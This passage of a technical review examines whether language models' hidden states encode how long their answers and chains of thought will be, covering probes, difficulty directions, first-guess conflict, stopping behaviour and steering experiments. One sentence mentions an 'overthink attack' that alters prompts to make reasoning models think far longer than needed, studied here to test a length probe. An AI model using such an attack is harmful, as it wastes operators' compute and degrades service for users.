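| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LMSYS | 536 | 167 | 189 | 224 | 800 |

Asking the model how long its answer will be works very badly, as it did for Dong and colleagues. On all three datasets, Qwen3's own estimates were worse than always guessing the median length, because their average error was larger than the standard deviation of the lengths, and the average error of a median guess can never exceed the standard deviation.

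BERT, a neural network that processes text, is a much stronger text-only baseline than word counts. The probe on hidden states beat it every time, by 5% to more than 50%, which makes it less likely that the probes succeed only by picking up obvious features of the wording. However, the hidden states of a model with eight billion parameters may simply represent the prompt better than BERT does. Showing that they contain information about that model's own answer would require comparing them with the states of a different model of similar size on the same prompt.

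**Draft-model states.** Many servers speed up generation with a small draft model that proposes several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. Wen and colleagues predict length from the draft model's states and argue that these suit the task because the draft model has to anticipate upcoming text. Their predictor had the lowest error in every row, but it has tens of millions more parameters than the probe, reads three layers of the main model and trains directly on length. When they trained the same architecture only to predict length, it did about as well before the first token and slightly better during the answer. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from a more powerful predictor rather than from training on drafting.

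In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose entropy-guided pooling as an alternative to using only the last token's hidden state. The method averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens, giving more weight to positions where the model is less certain of the next token. On their own benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was 103 tokens, against 127 for the last token alone. Three other groups reran the method and could not reproduce this advantage. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) got an average error of 113 tokens with the method on Qwen2.5-7B, against 64 for a probe on the last token. They found that the weights concentrated on a few tokens early in the prompt, where the states can't yet reflect the rest of the request. The reruns used other datasets, and two of the three groups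 were promoting rival methods, but Wang, Qian and colleagues' explanation fits how transformers work.

Yan and colleagues use the simplest design, a linear predictor on the last prompt token at one late layer, with 4,097 parameters for an 8B model. It predicts the square root of the length so that a few very long answers don't dominate the training. Across three models and three datasets, it had a lower error than every other method tested, including TRAIL and two predictors that read the prompt's text, and its Spearman correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. Part of this advantage may come from the small training set of 2,880 requests, since larger neural networks usually need more examples. Using all the layers instead of one lowered the error by only 3%.

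Length predictions can be useful without being exact. Wen and colleagues report that scheduling by predicted length cut the 99th-percentile delay for short requests from 59.8 to 39.0 seconds on a busy server. Improving the predictions can take more time than it saves. When Yan and colleagues updated their predictions while the model answered ShareGPT prompts, the average error fell from 155 to 142 tokens, but responses took 9% longer because of the extra work.

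### The limit set by random sampling

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, calculated how much error sampling causes in any forecast made from the prompt alone. They had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 ShareGPT prompts 200 times. For most prompts the lengths roughly followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the best possible guess is the mean, and even that guess has an average error of

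$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Averaged over the prompts, this gives a floor of 129.5 tokens. The researchers then trained ten predictors of different designs on the model's hidden states. The best had an error of 168.1 tokens, 1.3 times the floor. Eight others had errors between 169 and 193 tokens, and a version of entropy-guided pooling had an error of 467. Merzouk and colleagues found a similar result with a different model and different prompts: for Llama on GSM8K, the error was 1.2 to 1.4 times their floor.

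Answer length varies more for prompts whose answers are longer on average. For Qwen3-32B, Shi and colleagues fit $\sigma \approx 0.149\mu + 27$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the length of a prompt's answers, in tokens. If the letter to the landlord averages 240 tokens, its standard deviation would be about 63 tokens, and the best forecast would still miss by about 50 on average.

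The fit also shows that the model's chance of stopping changes over the course of a response. If that chance were the same at every token, the standard deviation of the length would be about as large as the mean. For the typical prompt, the standard deviation was only 15% of the mean. In one example, the chance of stopping rose from almost zero to almost one over roughly 350 tokens. The length may stay within a range because the model estimates it early, or because the content determines it, as when a recipe ends after its last step.

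Two other groups describe the lengths as heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long answers are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) fits distributions to the lengths of 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation was on average 1.09 times the mean, and the 99th percentile nearly 11 times the median. Wang and colleagues show prompts whose longest answer of 16 was two to four times the median length.

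The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In Wang and colleagues' data, an answer to a typical prompt differs from the median by 11% to 18%, close to the roughly 12% implied by Shi and colleagues' figures. The heavy-tailed cases are examples that Wang and colleagues selected. The other study's averages are much larger, but a few prompts with runaway answers could have raised them. Its prompts and perhaps its sampling settings also differed. Shi and colleagues allowed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which may prevent some runaway answers.

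Sampling noise doesn't explain all of the error in predicting answer length. Wang and colleagues scored their predictor against the median length of 16 answers to each prompt, which removes most of the noise. Its error was still 30 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, half that of a constant guess, and 114 tokens on open-ended chat. So hidden states only partly predict even the typical length of a prompt's answers.

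Shi and colleagues blame much of their remaining gap on training labels that come from a single random answer. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that such labels explain only a small part of the gap. Training on the median of 16 answers instead of one lowered the error by at most 15% in their eight settings, and in one setting it didn't help at all.

### When the prompt requests a length

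In all these experiments the model chose how much to write. Many prompts set a length, such as "in 100 words", and models often miss it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, attribute this to the lack of an internal representation of length. They trained four small models with two objectives. One rewards an answer for being close to the requested length $c$. If the answer has $L$ words, the reward is

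$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

The other objective shows the model its own finished answer and trains it to state the answer's word count. Scores on three tests of following length instructions rose by about 21 points on average, 4.6 points more than with the strongest rival method based on reinforcement learning.

Their diagnosis can be consistent with the probing results, which find length information in ordinary models. The probes predict how many tokens the model will write, whereas the instruction sets how many words it should write. A model's state could be used to predict a 160-word answer fairly accurately even though the user has asked for 100. The gain from training on counting doesn't show whether the original models lacked a representation of length, since practice could also teach a model to use information it already had.

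## What sets how long a reasoning model thinks?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. The thinking starts with a special token and continues until the model emits another token that closes it. The length of the thinking varies widely between tasks. In *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,082 tokens when counting the letters in a word and 10,796 on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students.

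One explanation is that the model estimates a question's difficulty as it reads, and this estimate largely determines how long it will think. Another is that the model quickly guesses the answer and keeps checking when its reasoning disagrees with the guess. Both could be true, since a difficulty estimate would affect the thinking from the first token, while a wrong guess matters mostly once the model has reached an answer.

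### Predicting the length of thinking

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that a model's estimate of a problem's difficulty sets how long it thinks. They tested five models on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Four were Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The fifth was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model.

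At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the token that opens the thinking, which is the pre-generation state. The probe predicts the number of thinking tokens $y$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - (w \cdot h_i + b)\bigr)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second term penalises large weights and pushes many weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training problems. Sheng and colleagues trained the probe on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

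The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in every model and tended to be higher in later layers. It was 0.84 in one distilled model, so a straight-line fit explains about 71% of the variation in thinking length. A distilled Llama model gave similar figures. The result extends length prediction to much longer texts, since these models could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem, whereas Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached 1,024 tokens.

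Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan their thinking length in advance, but they don't compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the question's wording, topic or length. They also don't report how well the probe ranks problems within a single difficulty level. A probe that could only tell the five levels apart might still get a high correlation over the whole dataset.

They tested the probe on 100 ordinary instructions and on versions of the same instructions modified by an "overthink attack" to make the model think for much longer than necessary. The probe predicted longer thinking for the modified versions, but the attack changes the text of the prompt, so a predictor that reads only the text might have detected the attack too.

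### One direction for five levels

Sheng and colleagues also looked for a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to difficulty. At each layer they averaged the pre-generation states of all the problems at one level and subtracted the average for the easiest level:

$$r_i = \bar{h}_i - \bar{h}_1 \qquad i = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.99 at the layer where they agreed best and above 0.9 elsewhere in the Qwen-based models. The vectors also got longer as the level rose, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking on harder problems. The model's state therefore seems to move further along a single line as problems get harder.

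The similarity is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because all four vectors start from the same average, that of the easiest problems. If the five averages differed only by random noise, the cosines would be about 0.5 instead of 0. The cosines would also be high if the easiest problems differed from all the others in some unrelated way, such as having shorter questions. However, the vectors grow longer from level 2 to level 5, which suggests that the averages keep moving in the same direction and counts against this explanation. Comparing the differences between neighbouring levels would test it directly.

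The vectors come from difficulty labels and the probes from token counts, so the two methods might identify different things. To connect them, Sheng and colleagues fed the vectors into the length probe, which gave positive predictions in most cases. But their formula includes the probe's constant $b$, which can make a prediction positive by itself, and they don't separately report the vector's own contribution, $w \cdot r$. Steering gives stronger evidence of a connection, since adding the vectors to the hidden states generally lengthened the thinking and subtracting them shortened it.

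### Difficult for whom?

The difficulty levels in the MATH dataset reflect how hard the problems are for people. A model may easily solve some problems that people find hard and fail on others that people solve quickly. So a model's difficulty estimate could track either how hard people find a question or how likely the model is to get it wrong.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for both kinds of difficulty in 60 models. They used scores from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In its simplest form, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

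$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty scores for AMC, another American school competition, came from students' results, while those for GSM8K, the school maths problems, came from language models' results. The best probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the AMC scores and 0.58 with the GSM8K scores. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans much better than how hard it is for language models. But the two kinds of score come from different sets of questions, and GSM8K problems are probably more alike in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank.

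In the full results, every model scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on AMC, including Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters and scored 0.84. Such a small model probably recognises features of the text that tend to go with hard problems, rather than working out how to solve competition problems while reading them. The signal also doesn't depend on training a model to reason at length. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.838, its instruction-tuned version 0.847 and the version distilled from R1 0.842. Reasoning training might therefore teach a model to link its thinking length to a signal it already had.

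Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, later compared the two kinds of difficulty on the same AMC questions. They measured a model's success rate as the share of correct answers over repeated attempts, and trained separate probes to predict this rate and the human difficulty score. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings, and two maths versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives Spearman correlations.

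| Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty** | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Question's words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Question's length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Model's own success** | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
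| Question's words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Question's length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Probes predict how hard a question is for humans better than they predict the model's own success, and the gap widens as GPT-OSS thinks for longer. A plausible reason is that more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the thinking, which makes success harder to predict from the question alone. The labels probably contribute too, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per question. As the model gets better, more questions will tie at five out of five, leaving fewer differences in success rate for the probe to rank.

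They also plotted the length of GPT-OSS's output against both kinds of difficulty. Length increased with human difficulty at every effort setting, and the relationship was stronger at higher effort. They conclude that the model uses more tokens on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. This is consistent with the model using an estimate of difficulty to set how long it thinks, provided the estimate is of how hard the question looks rather than how likely the model is to fail.

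The plots don't completely separate how hard a question is for people from how hard it is for the model, because output was also longer on questions the model got wrong more often. They also show averages over groups of questions, which hide the variation within each group. A stricter test would check whether, among questions on which the model has the same success rate, it still thinks longer about those that people find harder.

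### Predicting success before the thinking starts

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-OSS, with each answer decided by majority vote over five attempts, the average score across three maths datasets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of this fall comes from AIME, which had only 30 test problems, and the model failed just one or two of them at high effort. On MATH the score stayed at about 0.85. The fall on AMC, from 0.79 to 0.69, is better evidence that success becomes harder to predict, because that test set has 2,975 questions.

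On programming problems, a predictor that used only the words of the question did almost as well as a probe of the hidden states, scoring 0.84 against 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For a Qwen model distilled from R1, the word-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. That model's success probes also transferred poorly. One trained on MATH scored 0.74 on MATH but 0.52 on GSM8K, barely better than guessing.

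Success probes can be used to send hard questions to expensive models and easy ones to cheap models. Lugoloobi and colleagues chose among five options by subtracting a cost penalty from each option's predicted chance of success. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 30% of the cost. But running GPT-OSS at medium effort on every problem gave 91.4% for slightly less money than routing, so most of the benefit was available without a probe.

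### Topic, wording and length of question

A model could learn in training that geometry problems with many labelled points tend to have long solutions, and then think longer about every such problem without assessing any particular one. This would still be a rough estimate of difficulty, but a much shallower one than Sheng and colleagues' talk of planning suggests. A probe could make the same estimate from the problem's wording alone.

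On AMC problems, a question's wording predicts much of its difficulty for humans. Question length had a correlation of only 0.15 with human difficulty, but predictions from the words alone reached 0.72 to 0.74, and probes on the hidden states reached 0.83 to 0.87. The probes therefore pick up some information beyond the wording, but the wording accounts for most of their accuracy. Thinking length on MATH also rises with human difficulty, so it may be similarly predictable from the wording.

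Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of topic more directly in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. They trained a linear probe to predict human difficulty ratings in DeepMath, a collection of hard competition problems. They then measured how well the probe's predictions correlated with these ratings after controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token.

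| Model | Probe alone | First-token uncertainty alone | Prompt length alone | Probe after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the correlation remains positive, but it falls by at least half in every model. Controlling for a model's uncertainty about its first token may remove some of the probe's real signal, because that uncertainty could itself come from an estimate of difficulty. This matters most for Qwen2.5, where uncertainty has a correlation of 0.60 with difficulty. In Llama, both uncertainty and prompt length are only weakly related to difficulty, so most of the fall there probably comes from controlling for topic.

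Another result from Lee and colleagues supports the probes. They applied the DeepMath probes, without retraining, to 500 problems from MATH, the dataset that Sheng and colleagues used. The probes' predictions correlated with the MATH difficulty levels at 0.47 for Qwen2.5, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the distilled reasoning model. These correlations are much lower than on DeepMath, but they barely changed when Lee and colleagues calculated them within each of the seven MATH subjects and took the average. The part of the signal that transfers therefore can't come only from telling algebra from geometry, though it could still reflect finer distinctions between types of problem.

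### Attention heads for easy and hard problems

Lee and colleagues also traced the signal to particular attention heads, the parallel units within each attention step. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four heads moved the probe's estimate towards "easy" and four others moved it towards "hard". Distillation from R1 reversed the effect of the four "easy" heads, and Llama showed no clear pattern. The signal's location therefore seems to vary between models, even where a probe can read it in all of them.

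To test the heads, the researchers doubled the output of one group and cut the other's to a tenth. This moved the probe's estimate in the expected direction, but they had used the same probe to select the heads. In a later check, they used separate data and an independent probe, and compared the chosen heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation strength. The chosen heads clearly beat both controls in only two of six tests. In Qwen2.5, random heads lowered the estimate more than the chosen ones did.

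The effect on output length is also hard to fit with the simple idea that models think longer about problems that seem harder. When the researchers made Qwen2.5 treat the easiest problems as harder, its answers got 15% shorter, from 809 to 692 tokens on average. They suggest that the model gives up early on problems that seem hard. Llama wrote 267 more tokens after the same kind of change, while the distilled reasoning model wrote less than it did when they changed other heads of similar strength. Because the heads' influence on perceived difficulty is uncertain, these results are weak evidence against Sheng and colleagues, but they suggest that the relationship differs between models.

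### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang and colleagues propose that a reasoning model thinks longer when its reasoning contradicts its first guess, regardless of the problem's difficulty. When asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 counts three, but then writes that it thought there were two. It recounts several times and gets three each time, but keeps returning to its first guess before it answers.

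To measure this first impression, the researchers ended the model's thinking before it began, so that it had to answer immediately. They collected 64 of these direct answers to each question and measured their conflict with the answer the model gave after thinking. They used the average difference for numerical answers and the share of direct answers that disagreed for multiple choice. They then split the questions in each dataset into a low-conflict half and a high-conflict half. The table shows how much longer the thinking was in the high-conflict half.

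| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, Chinese prompts | 32% | 21% | 30% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 26% | 21% |
| AIME 2024 | 24% | 32% | 43% |

The AIME figures are the least reliable because that competition has only 30 problems and the researchers used one full response to each. AIME answers are also whole numbers up to 999, so the average difference depends heavily on how large the correct answers are.

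Difficulty could explain the whole pattern, because a hard question is likely to produce both a wrong guess and a long chain of thought. Dang and colleagues therefore measured how many tokens the model wrote before it first reached an answer. That number was nearly the same at every level of conflict, and the extra length came afterwards, when the model went back to check. This makes it less likely that the high-conflict questions needed more work to answer, but they may still have been easier to get wrong and so deserved more checking.

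The researchers also ran two interventions on the distilled 14B model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The model wrote 31% to 54% less after that point. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, by about two points on the logic puzzles, three on AIME 2024 and ten on AIME 2025. They take this as causal evidence that the question keeps bringing the model back to its first guess. However, deleting the question would also remove any difficulty estimate the model formed while reading it, so the experiment can't show whether the model wrote less because it lost that estimate or because the question no longer brought it back to its first guess.

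The other intervention is more informative because it left the question unchanged, so the question's wording, topic and length can't explain the differences in response length. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 statements of either the right or a wrong answer to a letter-counting question, then asked it that question. As a control, they trained it on statements about other questions. Where the first guesses had been good, training on a wrong answer increased the average length from 355 to 455 tokens. Where they had been poor, training on the right answer reduced it from 601 to 412. This is good evidence that first guesses affect how long this model thinks, at least on letter counting.

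Methods for shortening chains of thought don't remove the effect. Dang and colleagues applied four of them to letter counting, and all four shortened the thinking overall. But thinking on the high-conflict half was still 27% to 46% longer than on the other half, compared with 32% before.

The first guess is better seen as an additional cause of long thinking, alongside the difficulty estimate. Conflict changes the length by 21% to 43% within a task, but the same 14B model wrote ten times as much on AIME as on letter counting, and most of a difference that large must come from the task itself.

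### Familiarity and failure to stop

Thinking length also has causes that neither account covers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that the length of a chain of thought often reflects how close a problem is to the model's training data rather than how much computation it needs. This is another reason to be cautious about results from MATH alone, because the dataset has been public since 2021 and models may have seen its problems or close variants of them. Lee and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because it appeared after Qwen2.5, which reduces this risk.

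Difficulty also predicts length poorly for very easy and very hard problems. In work that Hu and colleagues review, models often write very long chains of thought for simple problems. On puzzles of increasing complexity, their thinking gets longer at first and then shorter, even when they have tokens to spare. If difficulty alone set the length, their thinking would keep getting longer as the puzzles got harder.

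Some of the excess seems to come from how models decide to stop. Hu and colleagues cite probing studies in which a model's hidden states during thinking indicate whether an answer it has just reached is correct. The models use this signal poorly and keep checking answers that are already right. If stopping decisions do cause some of the excess, even an accurate estimate at the start would only partly determine the length, because the model would still have to recognise when it had finished.

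## Does pushing on the length signal change the length?

Adding a length direction to a model's hidden states while it writes changes how much it writes, by a large amount in several experiments. The reason is less clear, because the push could alter a plan for the length or just make the model more or less likely to stop at each token.

### Steering ordinary answers

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the weights of their every-token probe, which predicts how many tokens remain. They split the weights by layer and added one layer's piece to the hidden state at every position while the model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table shows the average answer length in tokens. Positive steering strengths should lengthen answers, which were limited to 1,024 tokens.

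| Layer | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 318 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 111 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 | 741 |

At layer 24, the average length rises steadily from 155 tokens with steering at −8 to 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. The text also stays fairly natural. The unsteered model gives a probability of about 84% to a typical token of its own answers and at least 73% to a typical token of these steered answers.

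Pushing at the other layers mostly failed. At layer 8, a push of −8 produced 22 tokens of near-nonsense, and a push of +4 shortened the answers instead of lengthening them. At layer 16, −4 worked reasonably well, but +4 made 67% of answers reach the length limit. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so a push of fixed size probably disturbs the early layers more. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing these results, so that range is a best case.

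They didn't measure whether the steered answers were correct, so a 155-token answer could be a more concise solution or one with a step missing. They also didn't steer with a random direction for comparison. They note that the effect reverses with the sign of the push, as it should for a real length direction. But a random direction might produce a smaller effect that reverses in the same way, because adding almost any vector shifts the score of the end-of-sequence token and subtracting it shifts the score the other way.

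Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, ran a control of this kind on a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their halt vector is the average difference between hidden states after the model has become confident of its answer and hidden states before that point. At layer 6, the correlation between steering strength and length was −0.60 for the halt vector and +0.09 for an unrelated direction of the same size, so the size of the push doesn't explain the effect in this model. At layer 18, the halt vector's correlation was stronger, at −0.82, but the push that cut length by 31% there also lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%.

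A different method amplifies activity already in the model. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found single hidden units in Llama-2-13B-Chat that predict output length. Scaling up the most active of these units also changed output length.

### Steering the thinking

Sheng and colleagues averaged their four difficulty vectors, scaled the average by a factor between −0.2 and 0.2, and added it to the hidden states at every layer and position. Pushing towards "easy" shortened the thinking, and pushing towards "hard" generally lengthened it. The final answer stayed about the same length.

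Shorter thinking generally meant lower accuracy, except on easy questions, where the models could think much less without doing worse. The gains in accuracy came from pushing towards longer thinking. The largest was on AIME 2024, where the 14B model improved from 61.25% to 67.08%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so it got 14 more attempts right out of 240, and chance could account for a good part of that. On 500 problems from MATH, no model gained more than 0.62 points.

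Strong pushes towards "easy" seem to impair the answers as well as shorten the thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the strongest push cut the 7B model's output from 6,998 to 1,022 tokens and its accuracy from 34% to 6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. On the same questions, the strongest push towards "hard" shortened the 14B model's output from 6,366 to 5,137 tokens, contrary to the general pattern.

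Lugoloobi and Russell found that pushing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easier" made it write less and answer more accurately at every level of difficulty on the same 500 MATH problems. In their example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of space, whereas the steered model wrote some code and reached the right answer. Some of the shortening therefore came from breaking repetitive loops, which has little to do with a planned length. Sheng and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest model on a test of predicting what code does. The strongest push towards "easy" cut its output from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens and raised its accuracy from 9% to 26%. They explain that its very long responses tended to stop following the instructions or hit the token limit.

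### The score of the end-of-thinking token

Sheng and colleagues propose that their direction works through the token that ends the thinking. Pushing towards "easy" raised this token's score, making the model more likely to choose it, and pushing towards "hard" lowered the score. The score shifted much more than those of random tokens or the end-of-sequence token. This would explain why the final answer kept its length, since the end-of-thinking token does not end the answer.

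They argue that the shift in score results from planning rather than causing it. Part of their evidence is that steering also changed the scores of words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which often begin another round of checking. But these changes are too small to matter. The score of "Wait" changed by less than a ten-millionth, and the only sizeable change was a drop of 0.2 for "Alright".

They also tried to reproduce the effect by multiplying the end-of-thinking token's score by a constant. Multiplying it by 0.8 left the models unable to finish their reasoning properly, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Doubling it barely changed the length of the thinking in four models. In the fifth, it cut the thinking from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens but lengthened the final answer from 386 to 5,795.

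However, multiplying a score is a poor imitation of steering. If the score is 25 when the model is about to stop, multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 5, which divides the odds of stopping by about 150. Adding a small constant to the score would have been a fairer test of whether the shift is enough by itself.

### Shorter thinking without a plan

Suppose a model ends its thinking with the same probability, 1/500, at every token. It keeps no count and has no target, and its thinking averages 500 tokens. Adding $\delta$ to a token's score multiplies its odds against all other tokens by $e^{\delta}$. The odds of stopping start at 1 to 499, so the average length becomes

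$$1 + 499\,e^{-\delta}$$

Raising the score by 0.5 cuts the average from 500 tokens to about 304, and lowering it by 0.5 raises the average to about 824. Steering would smoothly lengthen or shorten this model's thinking without changing its final answer, much as Sheng and colleagues observed, even though the model has no plan for steering to change.

Shi and colleagues found that the lengths of a real model's answers to one prompt vary far too little for the model to be stopping at a constant rate. *SyncThink* (2026) tracked where the end-of-thinking token ranked among all the tokens a reasoning model could write next. The token mostly stayed between about 100th and 1,000th place, then climbed to first as the model reached its conclusion.

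The same push has much less effect if the chance of stopping rises as the model writes. Suppose the end-of-thinking token's score rises by 0.02 relative to the other tokens' scores with each token written. A push of 0.5 then adds as much to the score as writing 25 tokens, so the thinking ends about 25 tokens sooner, whatever its usual length. Cutting 200 tokens would take a push of 4. Such a model doesn't need a stored length either, since the score could rise simply because the text is getting closer to a conclusion.

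Stopping may even depend on a single event. *The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in Qwen3-1.7B the probability of the end-of-thinking token stayed very low until the model wrote out its final answer, then jumped in one step. When the author inserted the model's own answer sentence earlier in its reasoning, after the point where it could already answer correctly, the end-of-thinking token was the model's top choice in 94% of cases. When the same sentence contained a different number, this happened in only 8% of cases.

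The author concludes that the model stops when an answer it has written matches the one it has computed internally. Disabling four feed-forward blocks near the end of the network left the model unable to stop, although its reasoning stayed coherent. Copying in the full internal state from a real stopping point made it stop early in about 99% of cases, but the best single direction recovered only about 20% of that effect. If other models work this way, steering probably shortens their thinking by changing what they write before they reach the answer.

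### Steering also changes the text

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a direction that separates fast from slow thinking. The shortest responses of a 7B reasoning model tended to start with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the thinking to start with "To" made responses 5.4 times shorter on average, but the model kept only 60% of its accuracy on harder tasks. A single opening word can therefore override much of any length estimate the model formed while reading the question.

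They then collected fast and slow responses to the same maths problems and computed the main direction along which the hidden states differed. Pushing towards "fast" gave shorter responses with more direct steps, while pushing towards "slow" added checks and changes of approach. For comparison, they cut off the unsteered model's reasoning at a matching length and made the model answer. The steered responses were on average 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than these truncated ones.

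Lin and colleagues' result suggests that steering changes the reasoning itself, because if it only raised the chance of stopping, it should do about as well as cutting the reasoning off. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, though, since a forced cut can fall in the middle of a calculation, while raising the stopping token's score would tend to end the thinking at more natural points.

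An intervention can also change the text without acting on a plan. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a linear probe to estimate how far through its thinking a model is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They added the probe's direction to the last layer's state at every step. On GSM8K, with a prompt asking for concise reasoning, this cut an 8B model's average output from about 500 tokens to under 350.

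They conclude that the progress signal actively controls the model's computation, but their design can't show this. They made the change after all the attention layers so that it would affect only the next token and leave the model's stored states alone. It can therefore influence later steps only through the tokens the model produces. The push amounts to a nearly fixed adjustment to the next-token scores, repeated at every step. It makes some words more likely and others less likely, and those word choices shorten the reasoning.

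The effect on accuracy depends on the token limit. With a 512-token limit, the strongest push raised the number of MATH problems a 32B model solved from 36 to 100, largely because more responses reached an answer within the limit. With a 2,048-token limit, adding the push to the concise prompt lowered the number solved from 316 to 300.

A direction can also shorten thinking even if it wasn't built from length or progress. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used a pair of models that translate a hidden state into a written explanation and back. At 35 points in one chain of thought where Qwen3-1.7B was about to doubt itself, Vitenko edited the explanation to predict that the model would carry on. Vitenko then converted the original and edited explanations back into hidden states and averaged the differences to get a single direction.

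Vitenko added this direction only at paragraph breaks in the thinking, after the first 256 tokens. This cut the tokens written on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, probably because more of the checks were needed there. At full strength, the push also made the small model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

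*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built a vector from a single problem, using a long and a short version of its reasoning. The vector lengthened or shortened a 7B model's thinking on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. But pushing a model away from doubt or towards a terse style also readily changes length, so a change in length is weak evidence that a direction represents a planned length.

### How to tell a plan from a changed stopping rate

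Most of these experiments push on the model throughout its response, so the push can affect every decision to stop or continue. If a model stores a plan at the end of the prompt, pushing only on the pre-generation state should change the length. The opening words need to be the same with and without the push, because switching from "Okay" to "To" could shorten the response without any stored plan.

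Jayabahu and Adeleke's training experiments come closest to this test. They fine-tuned the model on 24 problems so that its states would imitate the steered ones from the point where it could already answer correctly. This shortened its reasoning by about a quarter, while training it to imitate a push of the same size in a random direction did not. When they trained the model to raise the push and then release it, it did no better than the original. The push had to last, which fits a changed tendency to stop better than a plan that one signal can reset. But the push came late in the reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out a plan formed while the model reads the question.

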